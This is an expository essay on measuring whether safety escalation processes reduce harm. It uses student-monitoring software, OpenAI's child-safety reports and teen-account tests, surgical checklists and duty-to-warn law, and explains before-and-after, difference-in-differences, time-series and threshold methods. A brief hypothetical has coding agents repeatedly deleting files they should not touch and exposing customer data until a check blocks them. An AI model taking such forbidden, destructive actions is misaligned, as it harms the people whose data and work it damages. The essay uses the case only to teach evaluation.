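A rough calculation suggests that the count is much too high. Gaggle claimed to have saved 1,408 lives in 2020–21, when it served about 5.2 million pupils. If all of them had the suicide rate that Hynes gives for ages 15 to 19, about 610 would die in a year. Gaggle could have saved 1,408 lives only if its pupils, including those in primary school, would otherwise have died at more than twice that rate, and only if it had prevented nearly all the extra deaths. The figure would be more plausible as a count of pupils who had made serious plans, which the second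 criterion records.

The true number of lives saved is probably above zero. In one case from the letter, a principal received an alert on a Friday evening when the school's contact database was down. He drove to the school with the police chief, found the paper records and reached the pupil's mother, who had not known how much her daughter was struggling. She found her daughter about to swallow a bottle of pills. The alert very likely made a difference in that case, but one case does not show how many of the other 1,407 were like it.

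Later counts are also hard to interpret. Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) claims 1,088 lives saved in 2024–25, fewer than in 2020–21, although emergency calls rose to 26,855. Perhaps fewer pupils had definite plans, reviewers read "clear and definitive" more strictly, or the software missed more of the pupils in danger.

### What RAND found

*Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (Ayer, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2023), a preliminary examination of such software for RAND, found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. It found no research that had comprehensively examined the software's effect on suicide prevention.

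Their interviews did produce some evidence in the software's favour. K-12 Dive reports that school staff and health care providers described cases in which the software identified a pupil at imminent risk of suicide whom the school's other programmes would not have detected. This is better evidence than a count of customers because it compares the software with those other programmes. It shows that the software can find some pupils in danger whom a school would otherwise miss.

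The interviews do not show how often this happens, or whether the help that followed an alert prevented an attempt. Without an alert, a pupil might still have told a friend the next day. Staff are also likely to remember a dramatic rescue better than an alert that came to nothing, and they may never hear about a pupil the software missed.

Three of the researchers, Paige, Boudreaux and Ayer (2024), later wrote in *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide*, an essay for TIME, that no study had checked whether flagged pupils were at risk or how many at-risk pupils the software missed. They added that nobody had documented how schools and police responded. The response matters a great deal. One teacher told them that a school had suspended a pupil with a mental health problem instead of arranging counselling. Many schools also sent suicide alerts straight to the police at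 weekends and during holidays, when no staff were available to read them.

Critics of the software can also overstate RAND's finding. EFF, an American digital rights group, wrote that RAND's research shows monitoring may cause more harm than good. RAND's essay raises that possibility, but it also describes the actual benefits and harms as unknown, and "scant evidence" referred to both. In 2025, when millions of pupils were being monitored, O'Daffer and colleagues still found little research on efficacy.

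### OpenAI's child-safety reports

Counts of referrals and reports raise a similar problem inside AI companies. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children operates the CyberTipline, reviews the reports, and forwards them to the police.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 reports for January to June 2026. The company's child safety report gives the figures for the same months of 2025. The 2024 figures come from Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025), an extract from a WIRED article.

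| January to June | Reports | Pieces of content reported | Pieces per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | About 1 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | About 1 |

Reports rose 79-fold between the first two periods, but the pieces of content they covered rose only 23-fold. The average report covered more than three pieces in 2024 and about one a year later, so part of the 79-fold rise reflects how OpenAI grouped content into reports. OpenAI may also report the same user or item more than once, so the number of pieces is not a count of distinct images or offenders.

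From 2025 to 2026, reports and pieces of content both rose by 69%. Several things could have caused this:

- **More abuse.** A larger share of users may have uploaded or requested abusive material.
- **More users.** The same share of a larger group would produce more offenders.
- **Better detection.** Software may have caught material that it used to miss.
- **A lower threshold.** OpenAI may have reported borderline cases that it would once have dismissed.
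- **More reports per case.** Staff may have filed more follow-up reports about the same person.

These factors multiply:

> Reports = users × share who offend × share of offenders detected × share of those reported × reports per offender

If the number of users and the share of offenders detected each grew by 30%, reports would rise by 69% (1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69) without any increase in the share of users who offend. Both 30% figures are invented, but they show that fairly ordinary growth could account for the whole rise. The WIRED article also warns that an increase in reports can reflect changes in a platform's automated moderation or reporting criteria.

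OpenAI's police referrals have risen steeply since mid-2025, and the company loosened its referral criteria in that time, so a lower threshold probably explains at least part of the rise. New laws can also raise counts. NCMEC attributes a change in reports of child sex trafficking to the REPORT Act, a recent US law, and believes it is now getting a more realistic picture of how many children traffickers exploit online.

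Reports can rise or fall whether harm increases, decreases or stays the same. For example, if OpenAI detected more offenders and the police arrested them, abuse could fall while reports rose.

OpenAI could narrow down the explanations by running its 2025 and 2026 detection systems on the same sample of conversations. If the newer system flagged 30% more, better detection or a lower threshold would account for that part of the rise. Human reviewers could then check whether the extra cases were real. Finding out whether the reports reduce harm would also require tracing what happened to them, for example how many led the police to a child in danger. Some reports are of little use for that purpose, including more than 133,000 that NCMEC received in 2025 with some link to generative AI but too little information to determine how the AI was used.

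### What adoption and activity figures can establish

Adoption and activity counts are better evidence of whether a process is practical than of whether it reduces harm. Gaggle made 26,855 emergency calls in a year, which shows that a company can scan pupils' accounts, review what the software flags and telephone schools on a large scale. But hospitals widely adopted emergency teams for deteriorating patients even though a large randomised trial had found no clear benefit.

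Activity figures also help a buyer estimate the workload. In 2024–25 Gaggle's software analysed nearly 6.9 billion items, and people reviewed 8.7 million of them. The company passed 482,203 incidents to schools, about one for every 18 items reviewed. One Vancouver counsellor receives three or four alerts a month, which is probably manageable, but a district with fewer counsellors might not cope.

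Vancouver's contract costs $328,036 for three school years, or about $5 per pupil per year. The Associated Press calculates that the same money would pay for roughly one extra counsellor. Comparing the software with a counsellor may be more useful than comparing it with no software, because the district could ask which would help more pupils.

Reach is harder to judge from the number of customers, because software can cover every pupil in a district and still miss most of what they write. The school district in Uvalde, Texas, where a gunman attacked a school in 2022, used Social Sentinel. The Texas Tribune's *More Texas schools are investing in online student surveillance* (2022) reports that the software flagged only public social media posts, but the gunman had sent private messages. The Vancouver counsellor also said that pupils find a workaround once they know the software is flagging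 them.

Records of daily work can show whether staff follow the procedure. Gaggle says that its reviewers read the text around each flagged passage. But The 74, an education news site, reported that its moderators faced pressure to review 300 incidents an hour, or one every 12 seconds. One former moderator admitted that she had been "sort of half-assing it". An auditor could check how carefully reviewers work by measuring how long they spend on each item and having experts reread a sample of the ones they dismissed.

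## Before-and-after comparisons

Gaggle's 26,855 emergency calls in a year say little without something to compare them with, and the cheapest comparator is the past. A company counts harmful incidents for a while, starts a process, counts again and credits the process with the difference. The trouble is that the difference includes everything else that changed:

> Observed change = effect of the process + change that would have happened anyway

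Suppose a company records 60 incidents in the six months before it hires reviewers and 45 in the six months after. If nothing else relevant changed, the reviewers prevented 15. But if a better model would have cut incidents to 50 without them, they prevented only five. If more users would have raised incidents to 70, they prevented 25. The company records 60 and 45 in all three cases, so it needs other evidence of how many incidents would have occurred without the reviewers.

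### Regression to the mean

Companies often introduce a safety process after a run of bad incidents. A more ordinary period usually follows an unusually bad one, whatever anyone does, and statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

Imagine a company where incidents happen at random and average 4 a quarter. Some quarters have one or two and others have six or seven. The company adopts a new review process after any quarter with 8 or more. About 5% of quarters are that bad, and those quarters average about 8.7 incidents. The next quarter averages 4, like any other. So even if the process does nothing, the company should expect to see a large fall:

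> (8.7 − 4) / 8.7 = about 54%

The company would see a fall about 96% of the time. If 100 companies followed the same rule, about five would adopt the process after any given quarter, and nearly all of those could truthfully publish a report of improvement.

A longer baseline mostly solves this problem. If the company compared the new quarter with the average of the previous three years, the spurious fall would shrink to under 10%.

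Regression to the mean also affects individual users, because software tends to flag people on their worst days. If μ is the average score on some measure of distress, x is a flagged user's score and r is the correlation between one week's scores and the next, then roughly:

> Expected score next week = μ + r(x − μ)

If users' distress scores average 40 and scores taken a week apart have a correlation of 0.5, a user flagged at 80 has an expected score of 60 a week later. A company that showed such users a crisis message could report that their distress fell by a quarter, even if none of them read the message.

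### Other changes at the same time

AI companies replace their models often, and a new model can affect the amount of harm more than a review process does. In Transluce's simulations, the newest models reinforced delusions or mania far less often than older ones such as GPT-4o. A company that switched from an old model to a new one in the same month it hired crisis reviewers would probably see far fewer dangerous conversations, even if the reviewers handled no cases.

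A rate can also change because the mix of users has changed. Suppose 1,500 of a chatbot's million users show signs of suicidal intent, a rate of 0.15%. A deal with employers then brings in another million users, of whom 500 show such signs. The rate falls to 0.10%, although nobody is any safer. Something similar could happen to figures for teenagers on ChatGPT. In January 2026 OpenAI said it would estimate users' ages and automatically apply its under-18 settings to children, according to *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families. Statistics on teen accounts could then include people OpenAI had counted as adults. The effect may be small so far, since the software did not reclassify an account registered to a 19-year-old when testers said they were 13.

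Changes in detection or definitions can produce a trend by themselves. OpenAI's parental alerts originally covered suicide, self-harm and violence, and OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders on 10 September 2026. Alerts could therefore rise this autumn even if teenagers' behaviour doesn't change. Changes in testing can affect ratings in the same way. Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT "High Risk" in October 2025 and "Unacceptable Risk" a year later, but it had added tests in the meantime and warns against using the two assessments to measure how the product changed.

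People also behave differently when they know someone is watching, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. If researchers sat beside Gaggle's hurried moderators to evaluate a new procedure, the moderators would probably read more carefully, and the improvement might end when the researchers left. Users can also hide their plans once they know about police referrals.

### The ChatGPT for Teens tests

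On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of settings, filters and interface features for accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to 13- to 17-year-olds. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had already tested teen accounts in July and early August, so it ran the same prompts again between 25 August and 28 September. It used more than 4,000 prompts in total, about half of them before the launch. Khaama Press' *ChatGPT for Teens Rated “Unacceptable Risk” by Watchdog* reports that, as the Associated Press noted, Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and from other companies it evaluates.

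For the crisis tests, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance which of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. They chose 201, and testers checked what ChatGPT offered in reply.

| Share of replies to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
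| Offered any resource (a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource) | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

This before-and-after comparison is better than most. The prompts were identical, so a change in the users cannot explain the results, and the psychiatrists had set the standard beforehand. Chance could still explain the smallest change, a 3-point fall (about six prompts) in the share of replies offering any resource, because ChatGPT can answer the same prompt differently on different days. If the 201 replies were independent, chance alone would move that share by 4 points or more between two rounds of testing about a third of the time. The 10-point fall in the share naming a hotline is harder to attribute to chance, particularly because it was concentrated in a few topics. That share fell from 63% to 3% on depression prompts and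 rose from 4% to 58% on substance use prompts.

The main uncertainty is what caused the changes. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and late September, and that its tests cannot separate the effect of such a change from that of the new teen settings. Replies also became about half as long, and the share containing a question fell from nearly all to 13%, changes that had little to do with crisis resources. New instructions for teen accounts could have caused this, but so could a new model that writes more briefly for everyone. OpenAI introduced the teen features gradually, so testers could have sent the same prompts on the same day to teen accounts with and without them.

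Only some of the Institute's conclusions depend on this question. Its claim that some protections "got worse with the new Teen mode" relies on the earlier tests and is doubtful as a claim about cause. Its finding that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals relies only on the later tests and the Institute's standard of 95%, but the earlier tests provide context, since ChatGPT had missed nearly one in four before the launch. Showing that a teenager can escape a parent's homework settings by deleting a prefix from a message also doesn't require knowing what ChatGPT did in July.

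The most worrying result, the missing parental alerts, can also be judged without earlier data. Testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent's account and posed as one of four invented teenagers, such as a 14-year-old asking for a plan to end her life. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. OpenAI aims to send an alert within an hour, but none arrived.

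OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive alerts, and that much of the testing took place too early. The Institute found that testers had linked some accounts for less than three hours and others for longer. Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* reports that the Institute stood by its findings and had confirmed with OpenAI beforehand that the teen features were fully live. OpenAI's reply explains the missing alerts only for the recently linked accounts. How much the test proves therefore depends on how many accounts had been linked for more than three hours, and the Institute gave no breakdown.

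The reply casts more doubt on the Institute's explanation of why the alerts failed. The Institute's wider crisis tests ran for weeks and produced four alerts, from which it inferred that alerts depend on a long history of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a message is. But the accounts with a long history had also been linked for a long time, which could also explain the alerts. Testers could separate the two explanations by linking new accounts, waiting a day and then holding the same conversations. Whatever the result, a parent who links an account during a child's crisis needs to know about the delay. OpenAI updated a help page to mention it only after reviewing the Institute's draft.

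The four alerts are too few for a comparison over time. The two before the launch arrived three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message, and the two after the launch arrived within an hour. Chance could easily explain this apparent improvement.

### The surgical safety checklist

Surgeons have argued for years about two much larger before-and-after studies. The results come from operating theatres and are not direct evidence about AI, but the arguments would apply to almost any review process.

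The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items. The team stops three times, before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves, to confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity, allergies and the number of sponges. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested it in eight hospitals in eight countries (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, 2009). Deaths fell by nearly half and major complications by more than a third. Four countries had set up nationwide programmes by then, and the surgeon Atul Gawande, the study's senior author, urged others not to waste time (Harvard Gazette, *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third*, 2009).

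Ontario later told its hospitals to use a surgical checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before each hospital adopted one with the three months after. Their main results, quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*, were far less impressive.

| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, all in Ontario |
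| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Who introduced the checklist | Local teams, with training and visits from the researchers | Hospitals, under a provincial policy |

Haynes and colleagues anticipated most of the usual objections. They didn't randomise because staff in the same hospital would have carried habits learned from the checklist from one operating room to another. They finished within a year to limit the influence of long-term trends, and cited a US surgical database that showed no substantial change in 2007. The mix of operations hardly changed. Complications fell whether or not a researcher was in the room, although every team knew about the checklist programme. Regression to the mean is also a fairly minor worry, since they picked the hospitals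 for their location, not for a bad recent record.

The researchers tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. At one hospital, however, complications fell by 40% even though the share was 94% both before and after. Perhaps the team communicated better in ways that nobody measured, or perhaps something other than the checklist had changed. The researchers also told each hospital about its weaknesses before the checklist began, so the programme included more than a checklist.

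Ontario's result is not a clear failure either. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. If the observed fall was real, it meant roughly 60 fewer deaths in three months. In *When checklists work and when they don’t*, Gawande fairly criticized the study as underpowered, meaning too small to detect a modest benefit reliably. But the interval rules out anything like the halving of deaths in the first study.

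Lucian Leape, a Harvard patient-safety researcher who wrote the editorial published with the Ontario study, thought the likely explanation was that the checklist "was not actually used". The hospitals' 98% compliance rate was self-reported, and Leape argued that someone will always tick the boxes if the rules require it. Gawande agreed that the province had provided too little training and that three months was too short. He cited British hospitals that claimed almost universal use, where observers found that staff followed the critical elements in only 9% of cases. British compliance with the checks before surgery was higher, at 55%, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

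This explanation is plausible, but both men had reasons to favour it. Gawande helped to develop the checklist, and Leape admitted in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015) to "a very strong bias" towards checklists. His interviewer raised the possibility that the early studies were biased or came from unrepresentative hospitals. Nobody had directly observed how Ontario's surgical teams used the checklist, so the study cannot show which account is right. If defenders attribute every disappointing result to poor use, no result could count against the checklist.

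Ontario may also have had less room to improve. According to a summary on PSNet, its patients were already about as safe before the checklist as patients in earlier studies were afterwards. The first study offers some support for this. At its four hospitals in high-income countries, including one in Toronto, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a change that could have been chance. But complications at those hospitals clearly fell, from 10.3% to 7.1%, which still conflicts with the Ontario results. Measurement may explain part of the difference, because trained staff followed patients in the first study, while Urbach and colleagues relied on administrative records.

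The best reply to Leape and Gawande is a 2014 commentary on the medical blog KevinMD. It argues for judging checklists the way researchers normally judge drugs in trials, by counting everyone assigned to the drug, including people who never took it. Whether this is right depends on the claim. A health minister wants to know what happens after an order to use the checklist, and half-hearted use is part of the answer. A hospital willing to spend a year training its teams wants to know what the checklist does when people use it properly, and the Ontario study provides little evidence about that. Gawande points to US veterans' hospitals that trained their teams, where deaths fell by 18% relative to hospitals without the programme.

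Regulators who order AI companies to have a person read every flagged conversation will face the same two questions. They could answer the second only by observing how reviewers work.

Later checklist studies have had mixed results. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 studies, including one of 6,935 American patients in which infections after bowel surgery fell by half but the overall death rate barely changed.

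### When a simple comparison is enough

A before-and-after comparison can be convincing without a control group if the outcome had been stable for a long time and the change is large and comes as soon as the process starts. The evidence is much stronger if the outcome returns to its old level when the process is withdrawn.

Suppose a company's coding agents delete files they should not touch about 40 times a week, every week for a year. Engineers add a check that blocks such commands, and the next week there is one deletion. A month later a fault disables the check, and deletions rise to 41. The engineers repair it, and the number drops to two. A new model or different work for the agents could explain one of these changes, but is very unlikely to have coincided with all three.

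A company that averages four incidents a quarter may feel encouraged if it has only two in the quarter after it starts a review process. But by chance alone, it would have two or fewer in about 25% of quarters, and none about once every 14 years. An analyst with data from many earlier quarters could at least check for a trend, as in an interrupted time series.

A programme to prevent bloodstream infections from catheters in 108 intensive care units in Michigan comes fairly close to meeting the conditions. The median infection rate had reached zero after three months, and the average fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months. Chance or a gradual trend is unlikely to explain a fall of over 80%. But The Incidental Economist stresses that the programme's checklist was only one part of it. The programme also trained staff, reported infection rates back to them and stopped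 clinicians who skipped a step. The comparison is therefore evidence for the programme as a whole and cannot show how much the checklist contributed.

Researchers can easily withdraw a software filter in a test environment, but it would be indefensible to switch off alerts about suicidal teenagers to see whether more of them died. An accidental outage could provide a comparison, but deaths are so rare that a few days without alerts would probably not show a difference. Some processes also have effects that outlast them. Reviewers who have learned to recognise threats may keep noticing them after a company drops its formal procedure, so harm might not return to its old level even if the procedure had worked.

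## Comparison groups without random assignment

A company that can't switch off alerts about suicidal teenagers can still look for a comparison group among people who never had the alerts. Because the groups weren't assigned at random, they may differ in ways that affect their risk. Researchers have worked around this by comparing changes in two places, projecting a long-running trend and comparing it with what happened, and comparing cases just on either side of a cut-off.

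### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a chatbot company starts referring threats to the police in one region but not in another. It counts cases of serious harm per million users in the year before and the year after.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region with the process | 12 | 9 | −3 |
| Region without it | 11 | 9.5 | −1.5 |

A before-and-after comparison would credit the process with a fall of 3. But harm also fell by 1.5 in the region without the process, perhaps because both regions got a better model. *Difference-in-differences* is the change in the group that received the process minus the change in the group that did not:

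> Effect = (9 − 12) − (9.5 − 11) = −1.5

The subtraction removes any constant gap between the regions, so they can start at different levels. But they must be on parallel trends, meaning that without the process, harm in the first region would also have fallen by 1.5. Nobody can observe that, so researchers usually check whether harm in the two regions moved together in earlier years. Similar earlier trends are reassuring, but they can't rule out a new cause that arrived in only one region at the same time as the process. If the company chose the first region because it had just had an unusually bad year, regression to the mean would also make the process look better than it is.

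Trends can be parallel in absolute or percentage terms. A drop from 11 to 9.5 is a fall of 1.5, or 14%. If harm in the first region would also have fallen by 14%, it would have reached 10.4, and the effect is −1.4. The choice makes little difference here, but it can matter a great deal if one region starts with several times as much harm as the other.

The process must also not affect the comparison region. If engineers use the reviewers' findings to retrain a model that serves both regions, harm will fall in both, and the difference between the regions will understate the benefit.

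Florida's red-flag law shows how much a comparison group can change the assessment of a policy. Red-flag laws let a court temporarily take guns from someone who seems dangerous, so they are a kind of escalation process, though unrelated to AI. Florida has had one since 2018. Psychiatric News (2024) reports that the state's firearm homicide rate rose from 4.51 per 100,000 people in 2017 to 5.28 in 2021, while the rate in 19 states with similarly conservative gun laws and no red-flag law rose from 4.50 to 6.85. Florida's figures alone would suggest that the law had no benefit or did harm. After adjusting for social and economic differences, the researchers estimated that the law was associated with 11% fewer firearm homicides from 2019 to 2021. They could not fully separate its effect from that of Florida's other new gun laws, such as a higher minimum age for buying a gun, which was part of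 the same package.

AI companies often launch features in one country before another, which creates a comparison group with almost no extra work. To use it, a company has to record harm in both countries before the launch.

### Interrupted time series

Sometimes a process starts everywhere at once and leaves no comparison region. An *interrupted time series* compares the level and trend of an outcome over many periods before and after the start. The usual model is:

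> Y = a + bt + cD + d(t − T)D

Here Y is the number of incidents in month t, T is the month the process starts, and D is 0 before that month and 1 afterwards. The old trend is b, the sudden change in level is c, and the change in slope is d.

Suppose a company's AI agents expose customers' data 60 times a month, and the number is falling by 0.5 every month. After two years, the company starts requiring an engineer to approve risky actions. Incidents immediately drop by 5 a month, then fall by an extra 0.25 every month. A year later there are 34 a month, whereas the old trend would have led to 42. The requirement has reduced monthly incidents by 8, of which 5 came from the change in level and 3 from the change in slope. Comparing the average month before the requirement with the average month after would show a fall of about 16, but the real effect, averaged over that year, is less than 7.

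It helps to predict which kind of change the process should cause. A rule that blocks an action should work on its first day, while training for reviewers might take months to have much effect. A sudden drop in the predicted month is easier to attribute to the process than a gradual change in the trend, since many other things change gradually.

The method needs many periods because the analyst has to know the old trend well enough to extend it. A line through two points always fits perfectly, so it doesn't show how much the counts vary. If chance typically moves the monthly count by about 5, then four months of data give a slope with a standard error (its typical error) of about 2.2 incidents a month, which is far too large to detect a decline of 0.5. With 24 months the standard error is about 0.15. Two years of data also let the analyst see whether a dip comes back every summer. Neighbouring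 months tend to resemble each other, so 24 months contain less information than this calculation assumes.

Even a well-measured trend might not have continued without the review process. This is a serious problem for AI companies, which rarely go two years without replacing a model. One remedy is to also track incidents that the process should not affect, such as those among agents that run on the same model but don't need an engineer's approval. If both sets of incidents drop in the same month, the new model is the more likely cause.

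### Threshold comparisons

Many escalation processes begin with a risk score. If software scores conversations from 0 to 100 and sends those scoring 80 or more to a reviewer, a user whose conversation scores 79 is probably much like one whose conversation scores 80, but only the second gets a review. Any sudden difference in their later outcomes is therefore likely to come from the review. Statisticians call this method *regression discontinuity*. Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell introduced it in 1960 to study merit awards, by comparing students who narrowly won one with students who narrowly missed.

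Analysts fit one line to the outcomes of cases below the threshold and another to those above it, then measure the gap between the lines at the threshold. Cases near the threshold get the most weight. Including a wider range of scores adds data but makes the users being compared less alike.

Staff discretion complicates this in two ways. Reviewers may refer some cases below the line and dismiss some above it, so that crossing the threshold only makes referral more likely. The analyst then divides one jump by another:

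> Effect of referral = jump in the outcome / jump in the share referred

Suppose staff refer 20% of users just below the threshold and 70% of those just above it, and that 4% of all users just below and 3.5% of all users just above go on to hurt someone. The rate of harm is half a percentage point lower above the threshold and the referral rate is 50 points higher, so referral reduces the risk by one percentage point for users whose referral depended on which side they fell. This figure does not cover users whom staff would have referred or dismissed either way.

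Letting reviewers change the score is a bigger problem. If a reviewer can raise a 79 to an 80 when a conversation worries her, users just above the cutoff will be more dangerous than users just below it, and referral will look less effective than it is. Analysts check for this by looking for an unusually large number of cases at exactly 80. A company can avoid the problem by keeping the software's original score.

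*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) applied this method to 412 million Facebook comments. (Cheng worked for Meta, Facebook's owner.) Facebook's software scored each comment for violence and incitement. It hid comments that scored above one threshold, and it deleted comments above a higher threshold and warned their authors. First-time offenders whose comments scored just below the deletion threshold had an average of 0.23 further comments or posts hidden or deleted in the following week. Deletion reduced that number by 0.12, or about half, and a reduction was still visible after four weeks. Hiding a comment had no clear effect.

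The result is good evidence that deletion changed what people posted, but the outcome is a surrogate. It includes only what Facebook's moderation caught, so a user who learned to word threats more carefully would look the same as one who stopped making them. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that they could compare deletion only with hiding, not with doing nothing, and only at Facebook's score thresholds.

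A threshold comparison can therefore inform a decision to move the threshold a little, as OpenAI did when it loosened its criteria for calling the police after Tumbler Ridge. It can't show the benefit of referring a user who scores 99, and most of the total benefit may come from such users. OpenAI's referrals also depend on human judgement, so there may be no numerical threshold to study at that stage. Even if there were one, very few cases would fall close to it, because OpenAI makes only about 200 police referrals a quarter.

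### The duty to warn

The best-known evidence that an escalation duty might increase harm comes from psychotherapy. In the late 1960s Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at Berkeley, told his therapist that he wanted to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, who had rejected him. The therapist told the campus police, but nobody warned Tarasoff. *The Tarasoff Rule* (Johnson, Persad and Sisti, 2014) reports that Poddar broke off contact with his therapist and murdered Tarasoff two months later. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Most other states later adopted a similar duty through their courts or legislatures, while some only permitted therapists to break confidentiality.

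Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, used the differences between states to estimate what the laws did to homicide. The economist concluded that a mandatory duty to warn raised the homicide rate by 5%, or about 0.4 deaths per 100,000 people a year. An earlier version with the same headline figure, in Edwards's dissertation, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (2011), describes the method in detail. It covers the 50 states and Washington, DC, from 1981 to 2003, and the model is roughly this:

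> Log of homicide rate = effect of a mandatory duty + effect of permission to warn + state + year + other causes

The state term removes lasting differences between states, such as one always being more violent than another. The year term removes national rises and falls in homicide. The other causes include unemployment, police spending, cocaine and state politics. The model is in effect a difference-in-differences with 51 places and many starting dates. It estimates how much homicide rose or fell in a state after the duty began, relative to states whose law did not change at that time.

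Edwards proposes several ways a duty meant to save lives could lead to more deaths. Therapists have to tell patients about the limits of confidentiality, and a violent patient may then stay away or keep quiet about the thoughts that most need treatment. Therapists may also turn away risky patients to avoid being sued. In surveys he cites, 25% of therapists in 1978 and 60% in 1993 said that patients had become more reluctant to discuss such thoughts. He acknowledges that therapists had a reason to exaggerate because they disliked the liability. His study measures homicides, not how many patients left therapy or stopped talking.

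### Checks on the 5% estimate

Edwards tested whether states had adopted the duty because violence was already rising. He found that laws due to pass in two years' time did not predict current homicides. He also separated duties created by judges from those created by legislatures, since a judge deciding a negligence suit is less likely to be reacting to crime figures. Homicide rose under both. The laws had no consistent relationship with car theft, larceny or robbery.

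The duty generally applies only when the patient threatens an identifiable person. Any effect should therefore be larger when killings by strangers are excluded, and it was, at 10% to 13%. This is probably the best of the checks, because a general crime wave would not obviously produce that difference.

A check using manslaughter is less convincing. Manslaughter is usually unplanned, so the laws should not affect it. The dissertation's main manslaughter table repeats nearly every figure from the homicide table, apparently by mistake. A second table, which dates court-made duties from lower-court rulings, shows no significant effect of a mandatory duty. But its confidence interval runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 12%, so manslaughter could also have risen by 5%.

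The estimate was larger at first. A blog post, *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment* (2010), reproduces the abstract of a January 2010 draft, which put the rise at 9.5%, or 0.83 per 100,000. The dissertation does not explain why the figure had nearly halved a year later. Both versions imply the same average homicide rate, about 8.7 per 100,000, so the change probably came from the model or the classification of the laws rather than from new homicide figures. This suggests that reasonable modelling choices can move the estimate by several percentage points. The 2011 results also vary with such choices. The 95% interval is roughly 0% to 12% if each law counts from the year it passed, and 1% to 9% if it counts from its first full year.

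### Objections

The effect is surprisingly large for the proposed mechanism. Edwards cites a British estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If that held in America, a 5% rise in all homicides would mean that killings by this group had risen by half. He replies that the relevant group is bigger, because it includes people who would have sought treatment without the law. That is fair, but an effect this size still requires a large change in behaviour among a fairly small number of people.

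The laws are also hard to classify. Johnson and colleagues note that Edwards counted 33 states with a mandatory duty while an earlier review counted 27, partly because he included states whose courts had only signalled that they would impose one. Leaving those states out would probably have increased his estimate, because homicide did not rise in them. A more serious problem is that a statute may reduce a therapist's legal risk by spelling out what she has to do. If fear of liability drives the effect, some of the laws that Edwards counted as imposing a duty may have made therapists less fearful.

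In a survey that Johnson and colleagues describe, 76% of psychologists chose the wrong description of their own state's law. If therapists everywhere behaved as though California's rule applied to them, the true difference between states would be small, and a study like this would normally underestimate the effect of the duty. But it would also be harder to believe that a change in one state's law had a sharp effect on homicide there.

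Since about 2018 economists have found a deeper problem with this kind of regression. When places adopt a law at different times, the calculation partly uses early adopters as the comparison group for later ones, although the early adopters are already living under the law. A survey of the criticism, *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), illustrates it with two groups and three periods. Here is a version with invented homicide rates, in which the rate would have stayed at 8 without the law:

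| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early state (law starts in year 2) | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| Late state (law starts in year 3) | 8 | 8 | 9 |

The law raises homicide in both states, and its effect grows with time. From year 1 to year 2, homicide rises by 1 in the early state and doesn't change in the late state, which correctly gives an effect of +1. From year 2 to year 3, homicide rises by 1 in the late state and by 3 in the early state, which now serves as the comparison, so the estimate is −2. The regression averages the two results to −0.5, which wrongly suggests that the law reduced homicide.

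Edwards's estimate may have this problem because five states, including California, already had a mandatory duty when his data begin, and he kept them in the analysis. If the duty raised homicide by more each year, the true effect is probably larger than 5%. If it reduced homicide by more each year, as therapists learned to use it, the regression could make a helpful law look harmful. Edwards found similar effects in a law's first two years and in later years, which is somewhat reassuring, but that result comes from the same kind of regression.

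The older method is sometimes valid. Athey and Imbens (2018), in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*, showed that it gives an unbiased estimate of a weighted average effect if the adoption dates are random. A company could meet this condition by drawing lots for the order in which regions get a process. *When can we get away with using the two-way fixed effects regression?* (2025) adds that if the effect develops in the same way in every group of adopters, the older method is also more precise than the newer ones. The newer methods generally compare each adopting state only with states that have not adopted yet. Applying them to Edwards's data would be fairly easy, but there appears to be no published replication or rebuttal.

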